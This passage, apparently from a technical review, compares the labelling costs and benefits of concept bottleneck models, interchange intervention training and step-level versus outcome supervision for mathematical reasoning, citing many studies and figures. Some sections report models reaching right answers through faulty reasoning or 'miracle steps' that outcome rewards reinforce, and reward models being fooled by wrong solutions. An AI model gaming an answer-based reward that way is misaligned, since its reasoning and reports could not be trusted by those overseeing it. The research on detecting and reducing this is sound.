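| 40% | 78.8% | 75.9% |
| 100% | 79.9% | 77.5% |
| None, standard network | 78.2% | 77.9% |

For the placenta scans, the bottleneck needed 40% of the concept labels to match a network that used none. With about 470 training scans, that is roughly 8,500 concept labels on top of 470 diagnoses. The improvement of 0.6 points is less than one scan in a test set of about 134. The labels gave the model readable concepts but no clear gain in accuracy. Koh and colleagues had found that a bottleneck could work with fewer diagnoses, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

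### The price of wrong concept labels

Cheaper labels tend to contain more mistakes, and bottlenecks can be very sensitive to them. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped each concept label at random with a fixed probability:

| Concept labels flipped | Correct bird species | Correct animal classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 82.3% |
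| 40% | 4.0% | 41.9% |

The animal images come from a second data set, with classes such as zebra and horse. In both data sets, wrong concept labels caused nearly all the damage, and adding wrong class labels made little further difference.

With 20% of its labels flipped, the bird network still predicted 91.6% of attributes correctly, but it made more than nine mistakes per photograph, up from about four with clean labels. About 23% of the attributes lost more accuracy than average, and for 189 of the 200 species, these included the five attributes most important for identifying the species.

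A training method that looks for solutions less sensitive to small changes in the parameters raised accuracy at 20% noise from 50.4% to 54.2%. Collecting repeated labels for each entry works much better if the mistakes are independent. With 30 judgments per entry and a 20% error rate, a majority vote is wrong less than once in a thousand entries. But this takes 30 times as many labels, and it doesn't correct mistakes that most workers share. All 30 judgments must also have the same correct answer, which is true of a species' typical wing colour but not of the spurs in 30 different knees.

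### Concepts that nobody labels

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the annotators with other models. The language model GPT-3 lists features that help recognise each class. Filters remove features that are too long, nearly identical to one another or too close to the name of a class. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, scores how well each remaining feature fits each image, and the bottleneck learns to reproduce the pattern of scores.

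This makes it possible to label concepts at a scale that people couldn't cover. For ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, the method used 4,505 concepts, which required billions of scores. Training took at most 20 hours on one graphics processor. The resulting bottleneck classified 72.0% of images correctly, compared with 76.1% for a standard network. On birds, the figures were 74.3% and 76.7%.

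The method reduced the need for concept labels, but Oikarinen and colleagues didn't show that it reduced the need for images or final answers. Their bird network started from one that had already been trained to classify birds in the usual way. The generated concepts can also suit a task poorly. On a data set of skin lesions with five classes, Hu and colleagues measured 55.4% accuracy for the label-free method, compared with 70.1% for their own network trained with a tenth of the concept labels. They suggest that so few class names give the language model too little information to generate suitable concepts.

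A newer approach finds the concepts first and names them afterwards. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) start from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites hidden activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They also train a standard classifier as a teacher. In each round, the method looks for images on which the bottleneck's predictions differ most from the teacher's, and for parts of those images that only the teacher uses. It then adds to the bottleneck the feature that best explains the remaining difference.

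Across six image data sets, the bottlenecks had 145 concepts on average and were 0.4 percentage points less accurate than their teacher models. The method also worked on news articles, where about 94 concepts were enough for 90.4% accuracy, the same as a classifier that used more than 31,000 features.

People now mostly check the concept names that another model proposes. Checking 145 names is far less work than making 62,600 judgments about X-rays. However, the teacher still needs as many examples with final answers as usual. The developer also doesn't choose how the model reaches its answer. If the teacher recognises a disease by a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images, the bottleneck will probably use that mark too. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but expect people to notice such shortcuts more easily in a short list of concepts.

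### Leakage

Even a network trained on carefully chosen human labels may not reach its answer the way those labels describe. For example, the unit for bone spurs might output 0.91 for one knee and 0.97 for another. Both values mean "yes", but f can respond to the difference. Joint training can make that difference encode something unrelated to spurs, an effect researchers call leakage.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. It rewards a unit for containing its concept, but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. They add a penalty on

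I(Z_j; X | C_j),

the information that unit Z_j provides about the image X when its concept C_j is already known. At zero, the unit contains nothing beyond its concept. The table compares accuracy with and without a strong penalty.

| Data set | Standard network | Ordinary bottleneck | Bottleneck with strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (computer-generated scenes) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
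| MPI3D (objects in varied positions) | 100.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 77.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 91.6% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Almudévar and colleagues deliberately left some relevant attributes unlabelled. In Shapes3D, the task is to name an object's shape, but the labelled concepts describe only its colour and size. The ordinary bottleneck still named every shape correctly, so information about shape must have leaked through the units meant to represent colour and size. Its concept predictions were also perfect, so testing concept accuracy wouldn't have revealed the leak. On birds, with about half of the attribute groups labelled, the penalty lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

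Leakage also affects how to interpret the X-ray result. Koh and colleagues report the fourfold saving for sequential training, where f is trained on g's exact outputs and can learn to use any information they contain beyond the concepts. Independent training prevents f from learning to do this, because f is trained only on the correct concepts. With all the data, the independently trained model's error was 0.435, not clearly different from the standard network's 0.441. A bottleneck that really restricted the answer to the ten concepts might therefore save much less data.

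Corrections also become unreliable. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint X-ray bottleneck with a very small λ, replacing its predicted concepts with the correct ones made the grades slightly less accurate. Opsahl and Antun made imperceptible changes to bird photographs, and for 57.4% of them they could change the predicted species without changing any predicted attribute, so a user would see the same explanation for two different answers.

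A network can also predict a concept from the wrong part of the image. Labeling a bird as having black wings doesn't teach the network to look at the wings. When Huang and colleagues removed the backgrounds from the bird photographs, the plain bottleneck's attribute accuracy fell from 90.8% to 85.3%, and its species accuracy fell from 65.3% to 36.0%. Some of this drop may be due to the unfamiliar look of the edited photographs.

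Concept labels therefore provide information about how the network is meant to reach its answer. A developer who wants the network to reach it that way must also constrain the concept units or test what happens when they change, as interchange interventions do for ordinary hidden states.

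## Training a network to match a given causal model

In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) made interchange interventions part of training, so that a network learns to compute its answer from chosen variables. They call this interchange intervention training.

The developer first writes a causal model of the task, a small program that computes the answer through named intermediate variables, such as the carries in column addition. The developer then chooses an alignment, which assigns a group of neurons to each variable. Training uses pairs of inputs, a base and a source. The training program runs the network on the source, records the values of one group of neurons, and copies those values into the network when running it on the base. It then makes the same swap in the causal model and uses the causal model's resulting answer as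 the training label.

In the earlier example, where 128 + 367 (the base) took its carry value from 121 + 361 (the source), the label is 485, which isn't the correct sum for either input.

Let C(b, s, V) be the causal model's answer on base b when variable V has its value from source s. Let N(b, s, Π(V)) be the network's answer when Π(V), the neurons aligned with V, have their values from s. The loss is

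Σ Loss(C(b, s, V), N(b, s, Π(V))),

summed over pairs of inputs. The matching measure of success, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs on which the two answers agree.

No term in the sum can be negative, so if the loss over all pairs is zero, every term is zero and the network agrees with the causal model after every swap. Geiger and colleagues then call the causal model a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that correctly predicts the effect of these interventions. The causal model can be an abstraction of the network even if the loss is above zero, because the network only has to give the right answer the highest score. In practice, developers can only sample the pairs, so they estimate the accuracy instead of proving that it is perfect.

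### A network that computes AND by the wrong route

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes AND. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and its two hidden units are

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂.

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.55 otherwise, so all four answers are correct.

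In the causal model, V₁ copies x₁, V₂ copies x₂, and the answer is true if both are 1. The alignment pairs h₁ with V₁ and h₂ with V₂. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping the first variable gives the causal model V₁ = 1 from the source and V₂ = 1 from the base, so its answer is true. The same swap gives the network h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.5, which add up to only 0.95, so its answer is false.

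The network gets (1, 1) right only because each unit also responds slightly to the other unit's input, which adds the missing 0.1. Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, so two variables give 32 possible swaps. Six of them fail, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%.

One training update on the failed swap above raises the two main weights to 0.5012 and 0.5512, lowers the threshold to 0.9488, and slightly increases the weight of each hidden unit in the sum. All 32 swaps then give the right answer. The two weights of 0.05 haven't changed, so each unit still depends slightly on the other input, but this no longer makes any swap fail. The network answers all four ordinary inputs correctly both before and after the update, so checking those answers can't detect the difference.

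### Pictures, commands and sentences

Geiger and colleagues then tested the method on three larger tasks. In one of them, MNIST-PVR, each picture is a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the correct answer: 0 to 3 means the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The training pictures leave out some combinations, such as any with a 1, 2 or 3 in the top right, and the test uses those missing combinations.

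The causal model identifies the four digits and follows the pointer. Geiger and colleagues aligned each digit with one quadrant of an early layer in ResNet18, a standard image network. For comparison, they used multitask training and data augmentation. In multitask training, small classifiers learn to identify the digits from the same neurons. Data augmentation pastes a quadrant of one picture into another and uses the causal model to label the result.

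| Training | Correct answers on the test | Swaps that match the causal model on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Multitask | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Data augmentation | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange interventions | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange interventions and multitask | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Interchange interventions, same position only | 0.1% | 16.9% |

In the main experiment, the swaps could also move a digit's neuron values from one position to another. Copying a 1 from the bottom left to the top right, for example, gives the network a combination that its training pictures lack. Without such moves, accuracy was almost zero (last row). Data augmentation creates the same combinations by pasting pictures, and it reached 90.9% accuracy without changing any hidden states. So most of the improvement came from having a causal model that could label new combinations, and only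 a few points came from intervening inside the network.

ReaSCAN asks a network to carry out a command, such as walking to a small yellow square, in a grid world. Its causal model reads the size, colour and shape from the command, finds the object, and calculates the horizontal and vertical distances to it. The network trained on 34,000 to 76,000 examples, depending on the test. The table gives the percentage of action sequences that were entirely correct, averaged over three runs:

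| Training | New colour and shape | New size and shape | New direction | Longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 56.0 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Multitask | 76.9 | 39.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Interchange interventions | 74.1 | 65.7 | 0.3 | 10.2 |
| Both | 80.4 | 74.8 | 14.7 | 25.8 |

The combination worked best on every test, but it still failed on most commands that needed a new direction or a longer sequence, although the causal model solves all of them.

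In MQNLI, the network decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, using a causal model with one intermediate variable, the relation between the two verb phrases. For example, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eats some bread". An earlier fine-tuned BERT had reached about 90% accuracy. Training with interchange interventions at the sixth layer or later made both answer accuracy and interchange intervention accuracy almost perfect. Data augmentation also produced perfect answers, but its interchange intervention accuracy was very low, so BERT had learned the task without storing the relation in the chosen neurons.

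Multitask training can't rule this out either. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used *pyvene*, a software library for interventions, to study how a 6.9-billion-parameter language model chooses between "he" and "she" after a name. A probe could read the gender perfectly from almost every layer and position they tested, but swapping activations changed the pronoun at far fewer.

### The price of the extra labels

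For each variable, a developer can form n² ordered pairs from n examples. The 500,000 training examples in MQNLI make 250 billion pairs, and the causal model can label all of them without human help. Geiger and colleagues used only a million, pairing each of 50,000 base examples with 20 source examples.

The network learns little from many of the pairs. In the AND example, only 8 of the 32 swaps change the causal model's answer. For MQNLI, Geiger and colleagues therefore tried to choose sources so that half of the swaps would have an effect. The pairs reuse the same n inputs, so anything they add to ordinary training comes from the causal model.

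Training a network to match a causal model requires the value of each intermediate variable, and for images this can again mean extra labelling. MNIST-PVR requires all four digits in each picture, whereas ordinary training uses only the answer. The digits came from a labelled collection, so no extra labelling was needed, but someone would have to label the variables in new photographs, as in a concept bottleneck. In ReaSCAN, the program reads the variables directly from the command and the grid, but a developer who has written that program has already solved the task.

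Choosing the alignment takes more work. In MNIST-PVR, each quadrant of neurons had to lie directly above its own digit, and aligning layers near the output didn't help. The choice also made a large difference in ReaSCAN. Each new alignment requires another training run. Each swap requires running the network on both the source and the base input.

All three experiments used training sets of fixed size, so they don't show how many examples the swaps could save. The closest measurement comes from Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Distillation for Language Models*. They trained a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher, and used the teacher in place of a hand-written causal model. The scores are averages on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks:

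| Six-layer student | Training tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 3.3 billion | 79.6 |
| Standard method | 0.1 billion | 75.8 |
| With interchange interventions | 0.1 billion | 77.1 |

Wu and colleagues report that their student kept 97% of the performance with 97% less data. But the standard method kept 95% with the same small data set, so the swaps account for only about two percentage points. The student also learns to imitate its teacher's way of reaching an answer instead of one that the developer has chosen.

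*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) also works without a hand-written causal model. Its learner intervenes on network components and learns to predict the effects, without being given a description of what each component does. This could reveal how a network works, but it doesn't specify how the network should reach its answer.

### Components outside the alignment

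Even perfect interchange intervention accuracy doesn't show that the rest of the network is inactive. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that should compute 3x + 2 in one of its three nodes. The network can do this while the other two nodes hold x and −x, which cancel when the output sums all three. Swapping the value of the 3x + 2 node always has the expected effect. But swapping only the value of the x node also changes the output, although the causal model has no variable for that node.

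Gupta and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks. After ordinary interchange intervention training, all the aligned parts behaved correctly, but other parts also affected the output. Their stricter version therefore adds a second loss:

Σ Loss(y_b, N(b, s, U)),

where U is a component with no counterpart in the causal model and y_b is the correct answer for the base. Swapping U should leave the answer unchanged.

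InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers trained to match given causal models, so how each one computes its answer is known. Researchers can use them to test methods for discovering how a network works. Each of the 16 networks in the main evaluation trained on 20,000 to 120,000 inputs, which a program generated and labelled, and training usually took one to eight hours on one graphics processor. The language model GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs that served as causal models, so for small tasks, writing the causal model also needs little human work.

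The strict loss covers only the kind of intervention used in training. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of swapping their values, some components outside the intended route still affected the output. They note that many researchers consider this test unreliable because it can put a network into states that never occur normally.

### When the causal model is wrong

Getting the causal model right can be hard, as in blood glucose prediction. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (Esponera and Cinà, 2025) used a simulator of type 1 diabetes as the causal model, with 13 variables for quantities such as glucose in the stomach and insulin in the liver. The goal was a network that could make the same predictions on a wearable device, where the simulator may be too slow.

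Two universities developed the simulator, and the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it as a substitute for preclinical trials. Esponera and Cinà still had to use the 2008 version, which doesn't fully match clinical records of low blood sugar, because the later official versions have no academic licence. They also compressed all time steps into one and removed terms that created circular dependencies between variables.

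With this simplified simulator, interchange interventions reduced the mean squared error by 96 (mg/dL)² an hour after a meal and by 128 after two hours. The results of different training runs overlapped, and Esponera and Cinà didn't test whether the improvement was statistically significant. When they restored the missing terms, none of their four networks improved on every measure at every time. The best one had larger errors than the best published models, although those were tested on different patients. All the data came from simulated patients, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method improves predictions for real ones.

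Esponera and Cinà warn that the training aligns a network with a wrong causal model just as it would with a correct one. They suggest inserting errors on purpose to measure the damage, but leave this to future work.

The training data can reveal some errors in the causal model. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the causal model's label should equal the recorded answer. But a causal model can pass this check on every training example and still be wrong. For example, bone spurs and narrowed joints might always occur together in a set of knee X-rays. A causal model that calculates the grade from spurs alone would get every grade right, but its labels for the swaps would train the network to ignore the joints. The network would then probably miss arthritis in a knee that has a narrowed joint but no spurs.

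Leaving intermediate steps out of the causal model is much safer than leaving out a cause. The causal model for MQNLI specified only one variable, and BERT learned the rest well enough to reach almost perfect accuracy.

### How far the method has scaled

The largest network that Geiger and colleagues trained was BERT, which has about 110 million parameters. The pyvene library later reduced the programming work to a few lines of code, but its developers still listed efficiency on larger models as an open problem.

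By October 2026, researchers had applied a related method to models with 8 billion parameters. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, fine-tuned language models to report the activation of one of their own neurons. The causal model requires only that the report equal the activation, and a computer can read the correct value directly.

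With ordinary fine-tuning, the reports closely followed the neuron's natural activity. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the activation with another value, reports about neurons in late layers mostly didn't change to match. The models had learned to infer the activation from other signals. Training on replaced values as well corrected much of this without making reports of natural activity less accurate. Larger models generally gave less accurate reports, but the advantage of this added training over ordinary fine-tuning didn't shrink with model size.

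The main experiments used 300,000 text passages to teach a model about a single neuron at a single position in the text. Models trained on many positions could also report on new positions, but none could report on neurons or layers missing from their training. With the total data fixed, a model could learn to report on about ten neurons, and adding more neurons required more data for each.

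## Step labels written by people for mathematics problems

A causal model is practical only when a short program can solve the task, which rules out most mathematics problems. But a person can read a model's written solution and mark where it goes wrong. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI collected such labels to see whether they work better than checking only the final answer. The DeepMind team found little difference in the number of right answers, while the OpenAI team found a large difference.

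### Grade-school problems, 2022

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the DeepMind experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with human-written worked solutions. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model in several ways. To supervise the process, they trained it to imitate the worked solutions. To supervise only the outcome, they had it generate 96 solutions to each problem, trained it on the ones with the right answer, and repeated this several times. The only human reasoning they gave this second model was five worked examples in its prompt.

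In the test, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. Raters then looked for wrong steps in 200 solutions from each system, all of which had right answers.

| Learned from | Solution chosen by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
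| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Worked solutions, then rewards for each step | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The two kinds of supervision led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but the model that learned from final answers made many more mistakes in the steps leading to right ones. In one case it correctly multiplied 6 face masks a day by 2 to get the number for two days, but explained that "there are 2 days in a day".

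Uesato and colleagues conclude that avoiding wrong steps in solutions with right answers requires either process supervision or a reward model that imitates it. They compare the rate of such solutions in the best system trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers, 12.4%, with the 3.8% in the last row. This comparison leaves out a model that first imitated worked solutions and then learned from final answers. When an outcome reward model chose among its solutions, only 3.7% of its right answers contained a wrong step. Rewarding final answers therefore did little harm to a model that had already learned to write sound solutions.

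The figures for wrong steps are also rough. Two raters agreed on 87% of these solutions, but most solutions were fine, so the raters would often have agreed by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.34. If a wrong step counts only when both raters noticed it, the 12.4% falls to 2.1% and the 3.8% to 0.5%.

### Two ways to count the labels

Annotators labeled solution steps specifically to train the process reward model. They compared each model solution with a correct one and marked the first major mistake, if any. Steps before the mistake counted as right, and the marked step and all later steps counted as wrong. One judgment per solution therefore produced about six labels, for a total of 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

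The outcome reward model was trained on 96 solutions to each of 7,118 problems, about 683,000 solutions in total. That is over 400 times as many, but a program graded them all against the answer key.

Because only 1,560 solutions had step labels, the process reward model started from the parameters of the outcome reward model. The experiment therefore measures only what step labels add to 683,000 graded solutions, which was little. Wrong final answers fell from 14.8% to 14.1%, or about nine test problems, and wrong steps fell from 4.4% to 3.5%, a change much smaller than the disagreement between raters.

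One reason may be that the outcome reward model had already learned to judge steps. It was trained with the same label on every step of a solution, based only on the final answer. Yet its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, and labels based on the final answer only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer in advance. When they used this reward model instead of the answer key for reinforcement learning, the rate of wrong steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5% without any step labels from people. They warn that this may only work in subjects where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

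The two teams disagree about which method needed less data in this experiment. Uesato and colleagues write that outcome supervision reached similar accuracy with less labelling, because a final answer takes one to four tokens and a worked solution takes hundreds. Lightman and colleagues, who led the OpenAI experiment, write that process supervision reached similar accuracy with less data. Process supervision did use fewer solutions with labels, but that count excludes the 683,000 graded solutions used for the process reward model.

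### Competition problems, 2023

Lightman and colleagues used MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, and collected far more labels, 800,000 on the steps of 75,000 solutions. They tested only how well a reward model could choose among solutions written by a version of GPT-4, and didn't try to improve the GPT-4 model itself. In this best-of-N test, the GPT-4 model writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and a program checks that solution's final answer.

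The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A solution with ten steps at 98% each scores 0.82. If one step drops to 30%, the score falls to 0.25.

Choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model selected a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions.

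Some of the test problems had probably appeared in GPT-4's training data, since people discuss them online. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the test on exams published after that data was collected. They used AP exams, which are for advanced high-school courses, and the AMC, a mathematics competition, with 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority vote |
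|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10/12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The process reward model scored highest on every exam, including two in subjects other than mathematics. Its lead over the outcome reward model was about 21 questions across all the exams, so the results for individual exams are uncertain. On the AP exams, the outcome reward model did worse than a simple majority vote.

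### Why labelling stopped at the first mistake

OpenAI's labellers rated each step as positive, negative or neutral, and for nearly all of the data they stopped at the first negative one. This makes process supervision easier to compare with supervision of the answer alone. Both indicate whether a solution contains a mistake, and the step labels add only the location of the first one. Labels on later steps would have given process supervision a further advantage.

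Stopping early also saved work. In a first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, people rated several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all were wrong. They spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions.

### A reward model in place of the labellers

The comparison on MATH was unequal. The outcome reward model was trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, roughly ten times as many as the process reward model, whose solutions the researchers had chosen because they were hard to judge. Training both models on the chosen solutions would also have been unfair, because most of those solutions had wrong answers.

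An equal comparison needed far more labels than Lightman and colleagues could afford to buy. They therefore let the finished process reward model stand in for the labellers and used it to train much smaller reward models, whose pretraining had taken about 200 times less computation. All the small models learned from the same solutions, between 1 and 200 per problem. They differed only in the labels:

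| Label on each solution | Source of the label |
|---|---|
| Location of the first mistake, if any | Large reward model |
| Right only if every step is right | Large reward model |
| Right if the final answer is right | Answer key |

Training on the location of the first mistake gave the best results at every amount of data. Of the other two methods, training on the large model's verdict was clearly better than training on the answer key.

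This is the best evidence that the location of a mistake is useful in itself, since that is the only difference between the first two rows. But Lightman and colleagues don't convert the advantage into a number of solutions saved. The stand-in may also overstate the benefit of process supervision, because it applies the same standard to every solution, and a smaller network of similar design may learn its judgments more easily than those of many different people.

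### Choosing which solutions to label

A reward model learns little from a label on an obviously wrong solution. Lightman and colleagues therefore mostly showed people solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions. They collected most of the labels in ten rounds and retrained the model between rounds, so that people labeled solutions the latest version had misjudged.

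"Let's Verify Step by Step" used small models to measure the benefit of choosing which solutions to label. A reward model trained on one solution per problem scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions selected for labelling, 80% were the wrong-answer solutions that the model scored as most convincing, and the rest were the most convincing of those that remained. The slopes of the fitted curves suggest that this method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random.

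The factor of 2.6 compares two ways of collecting step labels, so it doesn't measure the advantage of step labels over final answers. Achieving the saving takes extra computation, because a model has to write and score all 1,000 solutions. It also requires an answer key to identify the solutions with wrong answers. The researchers had retrained the selecting model between rounds when collecting the human labels, but doing so in the small experiments made them unstable and brought no further benefit.

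Only 14% of the solutions in the final data set reached the right answer, but 73% of the labelled steps were correct. A reward model can therefore learn from many correct steps even when most of the solutions are wrong.

### Why the results differed

Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the amount of labelling. In their small-scale experiments, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison that Uesato and colleagues made. Process supervision outperformed outcome supervision as the number of labelled solutions grew, and OpenAI's data set has 48 times as many as DeepMind's.

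The tests also placed different demands on the reward models. Suppose that one wrong solution in a thousand fools a reward model completely. The chance of finding at least one such solution is 9% among 96 wrong solutions and 84% among 1,860. A more reliable reward model therefore matters more when it has more solutions to search. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the outcome reward model performed slightly worse as the number of solutions increased, while the process reward model didn't. DeepMind's method gave the reward model less influence by combining the scores of all solutions with the same answer before choosing an answer.

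Step labels are probably also more valuable on harder problems, because a verdict on the answer carries little information when most attempts fail. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a mistake at each step of a problem. If it solves a six-step grade-school problem 59% of the time, the location of the first mistake carries about twice as many bits as a verdict on the answer. If it solves a 20-step problem 5% of the time, the location carries about 14 times as many. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Lightman and colleagues saw an advantage for process supervision at every level of difficulty in MATH.

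The teams also measured different things. OpenAI's 78.2% is the share of problems with a right final answer, regardless of the steps that led to it. DeepMind found its clearest difference in how often solutions with right answers contained wrong steps, which OpenAI's test doesn't measure, so the experiments don't conflict on that point.

### When the answer key accepts bad reasoning

Right answers with wrong steps also cause a problem in training, because the answer key labels the whole solution as right and an outcome reward model learns to accept the bad reasoning. This would explain why the large reward model's verdicts worked better than the answer key in the small-scale test. However, giving such a verdict would take a person nearly as much work as labeling the steps.

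These false positives are more common on hard problems. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports a manual check of 100 solutions that a model with 62 billion parameters wrote for MATH problems. About 8% of the right answers had faulty or incomplete reasoning. The rate was under 5% on the easiest problems and 30% on the hardest, although each level had only 20 problems.

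Lightman and colleagues think the MATH dataset overemphasises the answer key's weakness, so they treat grading by the large model as the fairer form of outcome supervision. For a developer deciding whether to pay for step labels, the answer key is the more relevant comparison wherever one exists, because it is the cheap alternative.

Choosing among more solutions doesn't eliminate false positives. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, checked solutions by hand after several kinds of search, some guided by outcome reward models and others by process reward models, and found that false positives persisted with all of them. The language model GPT-4o was also poor at detecting them, so a model of that generation would have missed many if it had replaced the human readers.

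Some false positives may come from memory. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a small model, trained on final answers, that sometimes jumped from confused reasoning to the correct result. When asked for the answer alone, the model had the right one among its 64 most probable replies for 83% of the problems where it had made such a jump, compared with 63% for other kinds of false positive. Rewarding final answers reinforces this shortcut. Scoring the reasoning against a rubric for each problem reduced the jumps by 71%.

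Larger models also reached right answers through bad reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems on which all of the small model's right answers were false positives. On these problems, GPT-5 gave 29 right answers, 4 of them through bad reasoning, and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, gave 25, 12 of them through bad reasoning. The rates are probably lower on ordinary problems.

### What the labels cost in time and money

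Neither team published what it paid per label, but OpenAI's data set, *PRM800K*, records the time spent on every solution. In the example that accompanies the data, the labeller took 4.6 minutes to reach a mistake in the third of 16 steps, and also rated several alternative versions of that step in that time. If that time were typical, the 75,000 solutions would have taken about 5,800 hours. Reaching the same result with randomly chosen solutions would have taken about 15,000 hours, if the 2.6-fold saving also holds for human labels. These totals are only rough estimates, because a single example may be far from the average.

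Prices for ordinary text labelling are too low to be a good guide to the cost of step labels. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) quotes a rate of about $0.11 per 50 words, or $0.67 for an example of 304 words. At $0.67 each, 75,000 solutions would cost about $50,000. But a labeller who needs 4.6 minutes per solution would earn less than $9 an hour, and the work requires someone who can follow competition mathematics.

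Finding such people adds to the cost. Only 21 of DeepMind's 91 candidates passed its qualification test, and the researchers later discarded the work of four of those 21, which made up 21% of the training labels. OpenAI admitted only labellers who agreed with its researchers on at least 75% of 30 test solutions, and kept checking their work afterwards. It collected nearly 1.1 million step labels and trained on 800,000. The rest were quality checks or came from solutions that the labeller couldn't finish.

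More detailed feedback was even harder to collect. DeepMind first asked its annotators to correct each mistake as well as mark it, but found it difficult to specify what counted as a good correction and had no easy way to measure whether annotators agreed.

In other fields, the labels take longer and experts disagree more. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to answer difficult medical questions and assess a language model's reasoning about them. The clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. Two medical reviewers checked 2,383 sentences in a separate set of arguments about surgery. At least one reviewer objected to 1,077 sentences, and both objected to 598 of those. By comparison, DeepMind's annotators agreed on the first mistake in 92% of the grade-school mathematics solutions that two of them labelled.

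Outcome labels can also take a lot of time when there is no answer key. For *OSReward* (2026), a test of reward models for AI systems that operate computers, three people judged each attempt as a whole, and the labelling and checks took about 800 hours. Marking the first mistake as well might have added little time.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes the result on MATH as a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up by using a safer training method, and here the method that rewards human-approved reasoning also produced more correct answers. This tax counts only accuracy, so it leaves out the thousands of hours of labelling that a developer would still have to pay for. OpenAI also cautioned that the result might not extend beyond mathematics.

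### Step labels for tool use

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) tested process supervision on questions that require a chain of tools, such as a web search followed by a calculation in Python. People checked the 485 test questions and labelled 1,731 solution steps. GPT-4o labelled the steps in the training data.

The reward models, based on a language model with 8 billion parameters, chose the best of 30 attempts. When the attempts came from an ordinary model, the process reward model chose a correct answer 42.7% of the time, compared with 23.9% for the outcome reward model. When the attempts came from a model fine-tuned for these tasks, the process reward model scored 60.3%, about 11 percentage points more than the outcome reward model. Its advantage was largest on questions that needed 9 to 12 steps.

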